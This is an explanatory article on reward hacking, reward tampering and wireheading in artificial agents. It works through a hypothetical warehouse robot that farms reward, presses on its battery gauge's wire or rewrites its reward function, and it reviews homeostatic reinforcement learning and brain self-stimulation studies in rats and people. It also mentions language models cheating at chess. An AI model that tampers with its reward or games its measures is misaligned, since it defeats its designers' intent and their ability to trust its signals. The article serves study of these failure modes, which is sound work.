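# When an agent pursues its internal wellbeing signal instead of its wellbeing

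## What does it mean for an agent to pursue its wellbeing signal for its own sake?

An internal wellbeing signal is a quantity, computed inside an artificial agent, that the designers intend as a sign of how well the agent is doing. Examples include a robot's battery reading, a hunger-like drive in a simulated animal, and a satisfaction score that a program assigns to its own state. Designers build such signals so that an agent that has to keep itself running can detect trouble before it breaks down. But an agent that learns to raise the signal may do so in ways that leave its actual condition unchanged or make it worse. AI safety researchers discuss this problem under the names reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading.

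### Agents, rewards and viability

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Reinforcement learning is one way to train an agent. At each step the agent acts, the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given what it has observed so far. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, and most definitions count later rewards for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, … and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after r₁ adds 7.29 to the return.

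Training adjusts the policy, usually in many small steps, towards a higher return. Because the future is uncertain, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a rational agent as one whose policy maximises the expected return, which is the average return across possible futures, weighted by their probability.

In a working system, some machinery has to produce the reward, which textbooks mostly take as given. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this machinery the reward process. It typically includes a reward function, which is a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number, and a mechanism that collects sensor data for that program. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind,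 from the observed reward, which is the number the agent gets. Most problems with wellbeing signals arise when these two rewards differ.

Some further terms come from biology. An agent's viability is the actual condition that lets it keep functioning. In a mammal this includes body temperature and blood sugar, while in a robot it may be little more than battery charge. Homeostasis is the regulation that holds such a variable steady against disturbance, and the set point is the variable's target value, around 37 degrees Celsius for human body temperature. A variable with a set point can be too high as well as too low. A regulator responds to a reading of the variable rather than to the variable itself, so a thermostat with a candle burning under it will switch off the heating in a freezing house.

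### A robot with a battery gauge

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries parcels and stops when its battery is empty, so its viability is the battery's actual charge. The robot has no direct access to that charge. A gauge estimates it from the battery's voltage and passes a percentage to the reward function. This reading is the robot's internal wellbeing signal. The set point is 90 per cent, and the designer has written a crude rule that gives the robot one point of reward for every percentage point the reading rises towards 90, and no reward or penalty when it falls.

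The robot can raise the reading by driving to a dock and charging, as the designer intended. It can also farm the reward, which means repeating a real action because it brings reward, without advancing the reward's purpose. For example, it can spin its wheels beside the dock until the battery is down to 20 per cent, recharge to 90, collect 70 points, and begin again. The gauge is accurate throughout, but the robot moves no parcels and its battery wears out sooner. Or the robot can tamper with the gauge by pressing on a loose wire behind it, so that the reading jumps to 90 while the battery keeps draining.

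Farming and tampering need different repairs. To prevent farming, the designer could deduct a point for each percentage point of fall, so that a cycle of draining and recharging would earn nothing overall, at least before discounting (the mathematics of drives deals with such rules exactly). Changing the formula doesn't help with the loose wire, because any formula that uses the same gauge receives the same false number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen reward, which calls for a better specification, from manipulating the measurement, which calls for an architecture in which the agent has no control over the measurement.

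An agent can tamper with its reward at more than one stage. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. Reward-input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function uses, as the robot does when it presses on the wire. Reward-function tampering changes the function itself, for instance by rewriting it to return the maximum whatever the gauge shows. An agent might also overwrite the reward in memory after it has been computed.

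| What the robot does | Actual charge | Gauge reading | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges when the battery is low | Rises | Rises | Intended behaviour |
| Drains and recharges again and again | Falls and rises | Falls and rises, accurately | Farming |
| Presses on the gauge's wire | Keeps falling | Rises | Reward-input tampering |
| Rewrites the program that computes the reward | Keeps falling | Falls, accurately | Reward-function tampering |
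| Overwrites the stored reward | Keeps falling | Falls, accurately | Direct tampering with the reward signal |

In the last two rows, the gauge still works properly but no longer affects the reward. So raising the wellbeing signal is the same as raising the reward only while the two are linked.

Some cases are borderline. A battery's voltage sags while the motors draw current and recovers when they stop, so a robot that halts just before each measurement gets a higher reading with no extra charge. It has not altered its wiring or code. Everitt and colleagues offer a useful test for the reward function. They say the agent tampers if it causes some condition to fail that the user was relying on, explicitly or not, for the implemented reward to match the intended one. If we apply this test to the gauge, whether the robot is tampering depends on whether the designer assumed that measurements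 would take place under normal load. That seems right, though it means that nobody can identify tampering from the robot's movements alone.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing that matters. The reading is a proxy for the charge, and the reward is a proxy for whatever the designer wanted from the robot. The general worry about proxies is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. In its usual form today, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

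Goodhart's law is too strong as a universal statement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the gap between goal and measure, and in particular on how often very large gaps occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). If the robot's gauge is never wrong by more than two points, a high reading guarantees a high charge, however hard the robot works to raise the reading. If a few unusual actions can make the gauge wrong by 70 points, a thorough search for high readings will tend to find those actions. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

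Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification that Manheim and Garrabrant published the year before. All four can occur in the warehouse:

- Regressional: proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest readings also picks the readings with the largest upward errors. Demski and Garrabrant think this the easiest form to beat, since a statistician can correct for known error.
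- Extremal: hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. A gauge that engineers calibrated between 10 and 90 per cent may mean very little on a battery that the robot has overcharged and damaged. This is harder to see coming, because the change in behaviour can be abrupt.
- Causal: charge moves the reading, but the reading does not move the charge. Pressing on the wire acts on the wrong end of the relation.
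- Adversarial: some other party exploits the proxy for purposes of its own, as a dock manufacturer might by selling docks that inflate the reading.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking along these lines. Hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The crude battery rule fails that test, because a robot that switches from ordinary charging to farming gets more reward from the gauge and delivers fewer parcels.

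### The word "wireheading"

Majha and colleagues trace the term to experiments in which an electrode in a rodent's brain stimulated "reward" directly. The word "wirehead" itself seems to have come by way of science fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging*, Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and in a collection the same year under the title *Death by Ecstasy*. It opens with a man dead in an armchair, grinning, with a cord running from a small cylinder on his head to the wall socket. Niven calls such a person a "current addict". A contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, skimmed the story without finding "wirehead", then found it in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. Another contributor claims that William Burroughs used it in 1959. Message board posts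 are weak evidence for either date.

Writers on AI adopted the word "wireheading" but disagree about what it covers. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses it only for rewriting the reward function's source code, and separately lists manipulating inputs and influencing users whose feedback trains the function. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, uses it only for direct interference with the reward on its way into the learning algorithm, and has separate entries for tampering with inputs and with the reward function. Majha and colleagues use a much broader definition, in which an agent wireheads when it corrupts its own internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. The agent may corrupt its observations, its reward function, the reward itself or, if its reward depends on its beliefs, those beliefs. They distinguish wireheading from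 specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the design of the reward, as when a program playing a boat-racing game circles one spot to collect a stray reward and never reaches the finishing line. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats wireheading as one part of reward hacking, while the forum post lists the two side by side.

Below, "reward tampering" means changing the process that produces the reward, either at the reward function or at its input, and "wireheading" means reward tampering by an agent on its own signal. The forum post gives a good reason to distinguish farming from wireheading. An agent that games its reward still cares about the real world, though in the wrong way, while an agent that tampers with its reward has in some sense stopped caring about it.

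### Two meanings of "target"

When people call a signal an agent's target, they may mean that training optimised it. The learning algorithm took in the reward after each action and adjusted the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They may instead mean that the agent itself represents the signal, predicts which actions will raise it, and chooses them for that reason. Pursuing the signal "for its own sake" has to mean the second, because the first describes the agent's history rather than how it works now. An agent pursues its wellbeing signal for its own sake if it would keep raising the signal after learning that this did not improve its actual condition.

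Suppose that training on the gauge has produced a robot that reliably drives to the dock when the battery is low. Several different policies would do this. The robot may have a habit of turning towards the dock whenever the reading drops below 30, without predicting anything, or it may plan to keep its battery charged, to keep the reading high, or to collect reward. While the gauge is accurate and the wire is out of reach, all of these robots behave alike and earn the same return, so training cannot select between them. If the loose wire is then put within reach and the robot learns what it does, a robot that plans for a high reading will press it. One that plans for charge will leave the wire alone because it predicts that pressing it would lead to a flat battery.

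Evidence that training optimised a signal is not by itself evidence that the agent has that signal as its goal. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes in a footnote that an agent that changes its reward function has not necessarily changed its final goal, because the reward function may not have been its goal.

An act of tampering doesn't settle the question either. A robot with no beliefs about gauges might knock the wire by accident during training, receive a large reward, and develop a habit of knocking it. An agent is "reward-seeking" only if it chooses an action because of a belief about what will be rewarded. Evidence of reward-seeking has to show that the choice depends on the belief. For instance, a robot might learn of a new way to raise the reading and use it, despite never having been rewarded for doing so.

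The opposite inference, that a system which cheats at a task must have learned to cheat from a flawed training reward, is also unsafe. *confusion around the term reward hacking*, another forum post, objects to this assumption. It cites a paper that explains such behaviour through cases of misspecified reward but demonstrates it with language models that cheat at chess, without examining the models' training. If the cheating has another source, repairing the training environment may not remove it.

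Much of the theory avoids these questions through its definitions. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for anything that optimises a cumulative reward signal. On their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. The agent doesn't have to think about reward to meet this definition, and they remark that competence often precedes comprehension. They also consider only outer alignment (whether the training process rewards the right thing), not inner alignment (whether the trained system ends up pursuing what the training rewarded). Their results hold for agents that optimise reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular trained agent does so.

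### When somebody else raises the signal

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles, describes a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is with its situation. The agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up. This description leaves open whether the agent or something else does this, which is an important distinction here.

If an engineer recalibrates the warehouse robot's gauge to read 90 per cent at all times, the signal is high and the battery holds no more charge, just as when the robot presses on the wire. But the robot has done nothing, so this is not evidence about its policy. Something similar can happen with language models. Researchers can measure a model's functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being known to have welfare, without assuming that the model is conscious.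 A developer can then search for inputs that push the measured score as high as possible. Goodhart's law applies to this search, so the inputs it finds may score well because of errors in the measure. Here too, someone other than the agent is doing the optimising, so a high score does not show that the model would seek such inputs if it had the choice. A design that keeps an agent away from its own gauge also does not restrain the people who built it.

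## When does a homeostatic reward track real viability?

Designers use internal wellbeing signals to let an agent weigh its own upkeep against its task. A robot must do this when it works for weeks where no engineer can reach it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews such designs, which borrow from interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The review lists accurate estimation of the agent's internal state among the minimum requirements, and defines the reward as the task reward minus a weighted penalty for leaving a preferred range. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may keep task success from offsetting internal breakdown. Simple subtraction cannot guarantee that, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty.

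Needs can also lead an agent to explore. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes an agent that has found water and must keep using it while it searches for food. The agent gets no reward for movement itself, but it learns to move because it cannot restore its internal state by staying in one place.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, have a more ambitious reason. They note that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should, like living things, have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. They propose machines that regulate their own bodies and might come to care about what they do. They expect such machines to have equivalents of feeling, to work better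 across different environments, and to serve as a platform for research on consciousness. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the core of the proposal as a robot that can sense peril to its own existence. The proposal depends heavily on the accuracy of that signal, because a machine that sets its sense of peril to zero is still in danger but can no longer respond to it.

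### Internal rewards as the result of a search

Animals did not get their internal signals from a designer. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to preferences of some kind. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. The designer chooses a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole lifetime, along with a set of environments and a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the agent spends a lifetime learning from that reward in environments drawn from the set. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

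r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learns from r.

The agent learns only from r and never receives F, just as an animal learns from signals in its brain and not from the number of descendants it eventually has.

Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living in a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box always holds food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the animal can eat only during the single step when the box is half open. Fitness is the number of meals. In the harder version, food appears only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. Of the 54,000 reward functions tested, the best one rewarded eating, but it also gave a hungry animal more reward when a box was half open than in most other states. The animal therefore practised opening boxes during the foodless half of its life and was ready when the food arrived. Some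 other reward functions led the animal to keep both boxes open even more of the time, at the expense of eating, which this report calls farming.

The other experiment gives a more extreme result. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and cannot see it until it gets there. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. A bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its faulty model of the world led it to expect food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function put a weight of 0.989 on actions the bird had not tried recently and only 0.147 on eating, and a bird with this reward ate 408.7.

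So an internal reward can serve the designer's goal better by differing greatly from it, at least when the reward compensates for the learner's limits. But this result holds for a particular learner in a particular set of environments. The animal had no action that changed its own hunger reading in either experiment, so the search could not favour reward functions that are safe against tampering. A reward function chosen this way may fail as soon as the agent moves to an environment where it can change that reading.

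### Drive, and reward as the fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from physiology instead and derive the reward from it. Their theory updates the psychologist Clark Hull's idea, from the 1940s, that animals learn whatever reduces a bodily need. It has these parts:

- The internal state H is a list of regulated variables, such as blood sugar and temperature. The set point H* lists their ideal values.
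- The drive D(H) is the distance between the two. For each variable, take the gap between its value and its set point, raise it to the power n, add the results, and take the m-th root of the sum. With m and n both equal to 2, this is ordinary distance.
- An action's outcome changes the internal state by some amount K, so that the next state is H + K.
- The reward is the fall in drive, D(t) − D(t+1). A rise in drive gives a negative reward.

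One variable is enough for the warehouse robot. Let its deficit be 0 when the battery is at the set point and 1 when the battery is empty, and let D be the square of the deficit (n = 2 and m = 1). The same amount of charge then gives a larger reward when the deficit is larger. A charge of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 at a deficit of 0.8, but only 0.03 at a deficit of 0.2. Charging past the set point lowers the reward and can make it negative. If the robot takes on 0.3 at a deficit of 0.1, it overshoots by 0.2 and gets 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03.

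Agents that learn from this reward can also act ahead of a need. Keramati and Gutkin test this against an older experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days, and when the rats then got the cue without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learns the same response, because a small rise in temperature before the ethanol prevents a larger drop after it. The theory can therefore reproduce a known result, which is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be.

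### What the return adds up to

Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for the drive after each step. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the next is D₁ − D₂, and the discounted return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, subtracted at the end of one step and added at the start of the next, where it carries one more factor of γ. D₁ therefore has the total weight −1 + γ, which is −(1 − γ). D₂ has the weight −γ + γ², which is −γ(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

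return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive. When γ is below 1, the factor 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can raise its return only by lowering the weighted sum of later drives. Maximising reward therefore means staying close to the set point, with the near future counting for more than the distant future. Since drive is never negative, the return cannot exceed D₀, and some designers hope to use this cap as a safeguard.

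If the run stops after T steps, no later step cancels part of the last drive, so the return contains the full term −γᵀ⁻¹D_T. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their proof to paths that end at the set point, where this term is zero. The term matters for a robot discussed below, whose path ends because its battery is empty.

At γ = 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so all the intermediate drives drop out, leaving only the difference between the first and last, D₀ − D_T. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's hill walk from a drop-off point to a pickup point, where height represents drive. If every moment counts equally, climbs and descents offset each other no matter when they happen, so all routes between the two points get the same score. If earlier moments count for more, the best route descends immediately, stays at the bottom for as long as possible, and climbs to the pickup point at the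 end.

Suppose two robots both start at a drive of 0.64. The first charges fully in the first step and stays charged, so its drives are 0, 0 and 0. The second lets its deficit grow to 0.9 and waits before it charges, so its drives are 0.81, 0.81 and 0. With γ = 1, each robot earns a total of 0.64, although the second spent most of the time nearly empty. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 0.64 but the second earns about 0.49. The theory therefore depends on γ being below 1, and the later nutrition model in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also requires this.

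A very low γ causes a different problem, because the agent does whatever lowers its drive now. Even when γ is 0.9, the drive twenty steps ahead has a weight of only 0.0135 in the return, compared with 0.1 for the drive one step ahead.

The identity also solves the crude battery rule's farming problem. With reward equal to the fall in drive, a robot that drains its battery from the set point to a deficit of 0.7 loses 0.49 in reward and regains it when it recharges. At γ = 0.9, draining in one step and recharging in the next earns −0.49 + 0.44 = −0.05, so the robot does better to stay charged and carry parcels.

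### The reading has to equal the true state

The identity holds for any series of numbers, and a robot computes its drive from a gauge reading, not from the battery's true charge. The proof therefore shows that the policy with the highest return keeps the deficit on the gauge low. To conclude that this policy also keeps the battery charged, we must also assume that the reading equals the true charge along every path the robot could take, including paths that no robot would take by accident.

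Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge a version of this premise. Their model assumes that the agent fully observes its internal state. They also separate the true effect of food or water, K, from the effect an animal estimates by taste and smell, since digestion is too slow to provide a reward at the moment of eating. They write that their equivalence between reward and stability holds only while the estimate is unbiased, and that otherwise "pathological conditions could emerge". They explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, as an overestimate. An experiment from 1969 shows an error in the other direction. Thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water switched to a new key if it delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in it if it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The water in the tube would have relieved their thirst,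 but they did not sense it arriving, so by the theory it brought no reward.

Their treatment of overeating makes the link to a faulty gauge exact. Suppose very palatable food brings a fixed bonus T on top of the fall in drive. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect on behaviour as moving the set point up by T/2K. It also has the same effect as a gauge that understates the internal state by T/2K, so the agent behaves as if it were hungrier than it is. An observer who sees only the overeating cannot tell whether the goal or the reading is wrong. (Keramati and others later extended the theory to cocaine addiction.)

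In these cases the estimate is wrong because the world contains misleading food. The warehouse robot can make its own estimate wrong. Suppose its deficit is 0.8, so its drive is 0.64. Charging until the deficit is 0.2 lowers the drive to 0.04 and earns the robot a reward of 0.60. Pressing on the gauge's wire so that the gauge shows no deficit lowers the drive to zero and earns 0.64. The true deficit is still 0.8, however, and if it grows by 0.05 each step, it reaches 1 and the robot stops four steps later.

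| Moment | True deficit | True drive | Deficit on the gauge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | – |
| Robot resets the gauge | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 step later | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps later | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps later | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 steps later | 1.00 (empty) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on the true charge would have come to −0.36 over the same period, before discounting.

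The margin of 0.04 in favour of tampering would vanish if the robot could charge fully in a single step, but real charging takes time. If the robot first has to drive for two steps, during which its deficit grows to 0.9, and then charges to 0.2 and holds that level, its return at γ = 0.9 is about 0.46, while the return from the wire is still 0.64. Discounting, which the theory needs, favours the quickest way to a low reading, so the wire's advantage grows as the dock gets further away.

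With this kind of reward, an empty battery does not deter the robot, even though a robot that has stopped collects no more reward. When a run ends, the last drive has weight γᵀ⁻¹ in the return, which is exactly the total weight it would have had if the robot had stayed at that drive forever. For the robot with the reset gauge, the last drive is zero, so running flat counts the same as permanent perfect health. The identity contains no separate penalty for breaking down, though a designer can add one.

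### Smaller errors and missing variables

A gauge can be wrong without such results, as long as its error stays within a narrow limit. Even random error that averages out to zero can affect reward, because with a squared drive, its variance adds to the average drive. If the variance stays constant, this addition cancels when the robot subtracts one drive from the next to calculate reward. But an action that makes the gauge steadier earns reward without adding any charge. Candia-Rivera's equations add a random error term at each step, which covers a noisy sensor but not an error that the agent causes through its choice of action.

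An accurate gauge is also of limited use if the drive leaves out something that can destroy the agent. A robot whose drive contains only charge may keep its battery in excellent condition while its motors burn out. The drive can also penalize a fatal change too little. With a squared deficit, the fatal step from 0.95 to 1.00 brings a penalty of about 0.10, much smaller than the 0.60 reward for an ordinary charge. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the properties of drive fit the curves relating an animal's internal state to its chance of survival. If a designer sets the drive to the negative logarithm of the chance of survival, it rises without limit as that chance approaches zero. This makes the drive a better measure of viability, but it doesn't protect the reading the agent computes it from.

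### Homeostatic agents of 2025 and 2026

Yoshida and colleagues note that a hungry agent typically cannot return to a proper internal state instantly from within, and has to acquire resources. This is true of the agent's body but may not apply to its internal reading of that body, because an agent that can change the reading directly can restore it instantly without acquiring anything. In recent simulations the assumption holds because the programmers gave the agent no action that could break it.

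In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) rewarded simulated agents for reducing drive, to find out when one would feed another. In the simplest version, each agent's energy is either high, with a drive of about 0.05, or low, with a drive of about 3.00. Only one of the two agents has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own drive, it rarely passed any food, even if it could observe its partner's energy. When half of its partner's drive was added to its own, it shared, and both agents stayed alive much longer. In larger versions, the agents can also move and pick up food. In every version, an action can change a reading only by changing an agent's energy.

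The coupling means that the agent's reading of its partner's energy must also stay accurate. At first the simulator supplies the true value. In later experiments the agent infers it from the partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from the partner's internal state. The agent learns to decode these numbers by practising on its own expressions, and the decoder is trained for accuracy rather than reward. Outside a simulation, an agent might find it easier to change its partner's expression than to feed the partner.

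An older design shows how much such work assumes about measurement. In *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, Ovalle and Lucas (2020) gave an agent playing Flappy Bird a signal that is 1 while the agent is still in play and 0 otherwise. The agent received no reward for points. It came to prefer the value 1 only because it observed that value most often, and it learned to fly between the pipes to keep the signal at 1. Ovalle and Lucas say their model assumes the agent can measure its own integrity. If the signal had stuck at 1, a crash would have looked the same to the agent as continued flight.

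Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, come closest to giving an agent some influence over its own readings. Their agent has to find food and water in a small grid and survive for 60 steps, using four noisy readings of its body. If it attends to all four equally, each is correct 65 per cent of the time. It can instead sharpen the reading for the need it believes is most urgent, which makes that reading correct 90 per cent of the time but lowers the others to about 57 per cent. The agent survived 41.4 per cent of episodes with this selective attention, against 19.9 per cent with even attention. An agent that sharpened the reading for its least urgent need did worse than one with even attention, so the gain comes from better information about real needs. These results support the view that an accurate signal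 helps an agent stay alive.

The agent can choose which reading to sharpen but cannot set its value. Grimbly and colleagues also wrote the rule for that choice by hand, and they mention a learned rule as a natural next step. They acknowledge that the mechanism could misdirect attention if the agent's beliefs about its needs were badly wrong, a case they did not test. A learned rule would carry a further risk, depending on what it learned from. Instead of receiving a reward in the usual sense, the agent scores each plan by how closely the readings it expects match those it prefers, which are those of a full body. When a need is badly depleted, a sharp reading is almost sure to show the depletion, while a blurred one will sometimes show a higher level by mistake and so gets a better score. If the agent learned to direct its attention by that score alone, it could improve its score by blurring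 the readings of badly depleted needs.

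## What do animals and people do when they can reach the signal directly?

The simulated agents described above could not change their own readings. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have given animals something close to that ability by connecting a lever to an electrode in the brain. The results became the standard illustration of wireheading, although popular accounts of them are partly wrong.

### Rats with a lever

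James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalls giving a rat half a second of current each time it entered one corner of an enclosure, and seeing it return sooner after each pulse. For their 1954 paper, they let rats control the current. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent a brief current to one spot in its brain, then 30 minutes in which the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals that contained at least one press.

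SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the results for 15 rats. Four had electrodes in the septal area, in the forebrain. They pressed a lever in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals with the current on, and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. The drop shows that they were pressing for the current and not from restlessness. Three rats with electrodes elsewhere never pressed while the current was on but did press once it was off, so the current there was probably unpleasant. In Olds's own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the first rat to use a lever pressed it about every five seconds, and only about seven more times after the current stopped.

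How often a rat presses to stimulate its brain depends heavily on where the electrode is. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, around 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus (a small region that helps regulate hunger, thirst and temperature), and up to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down much earlier.

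Rats also learned to run a maze to reach the lever. Their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days, so they were not just reacting to the previous pulse. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

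### When did rats stop eating?

The rats in the 1954 experiment ate normally outside the box, according to SimpleStudy, and Olds and Milner killed them afterwards to examine their brains. The popular story that they pressed the lever until they starved to death comes from later experiments, in which some rats did give up food. Those rats had electrodes in or near one particular tract, had to press the lever to get the current, and could eat only during the short session in which they could press it.

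In *Effects of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation on Bar Pressing for Food*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats a limited time each day with both food and stimulation. All the rats with septal electrodes kept their weight up. Four of the ten with hypothalamic electrodes did too, but the other six largely ignored the food. Olds describes an experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, enough to stay healthy, and gave up food almost entirely once they could choose stimulation instead. He writes that they would have died "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter", which is a reasonable prediction rather than an observed result.

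Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats that could get water, and later food, only during a daily 30-minute session. When a second lever offered brain stimulation, the same eight rats almost stopped pressing for water and, later, for food. The other eight kept eating and drinking. Seven of the self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in an area where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle.

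Rossi and Stutz also recorded the pattern of stimulation each rat gave itself and later played it back while only the food or water lever worked. Receiving the same current without having to press for it did not significantly reduce the rats' pressing for food or water. So the current had competed with food and water for the rats' effort without removing their hunger or thirst. The warehouse robot that presses on its gauge is different, because a reading of 90 per cent leaves it no reason to charge. The electrode is more like direct tampering with the reward signal, where the gauge stays accurate but no longer determines what the agent does.

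*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a later experiment in which rats received continuous stimulation of the same tract for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while stimulation continued. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that the reward outweighs the need to eat. But these rats did not have to choose between stimulation and food, so the result agrees with Rossi and Stutz's playback test and does not contradict their choice test.

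The short feeding session is dangerous even without electrodes. *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (Boakes, 2007) reviews experiments in which rats had a running wheel and an hour a day with food. In the first systematic study, all ten rats lost so much weight that the experimenters had to remove them within 14 days. Longer feeding periods made such severe weight loss less likely, and rats that had two weeks to get used to the schedule before they got the wheel lost weight more slowly. Slow adjustment is a poor explanation of Rossi and Stutz's result, since they waited for stable weights before offering the choice between current and food. Still, a rat with one short meal a day has little feeding time to lose to any distraction.

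Rats do not always choose stimulation over other rewards, or seek the strongest current available. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats offered a choice between stimulation and sugar pellets either preferred the sugar or had no preference. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats one lever that raised the current slightly with each press and another that lowered it. Both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range, perhaps because a stronger current spread to areas where it was unpleasant.

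### People with electrodes

The human cases are few and hard to interpret. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment published in 1963 by Bishop and colleagues, who worked under the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University. They placed electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. His behavior looks more like obedience than craving. In earlier tests with a single lever, he had pressed steadily, but he kept pressing at the same rate after the experimenters turned the current off, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He also ignored a tray of food after seven hours without eating, and later said he had known he could stop to eat.

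*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) concludes from two patients that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient kept pressing a button that gave him the frustrating feeling of almost recalling a memory. A later patient, known as B-19, did report pleasure, and pleaded for a few more presses whenever the researchers took the device away. But Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which was abusive and gave the patient reasons to report what the researchers hoped to hear.

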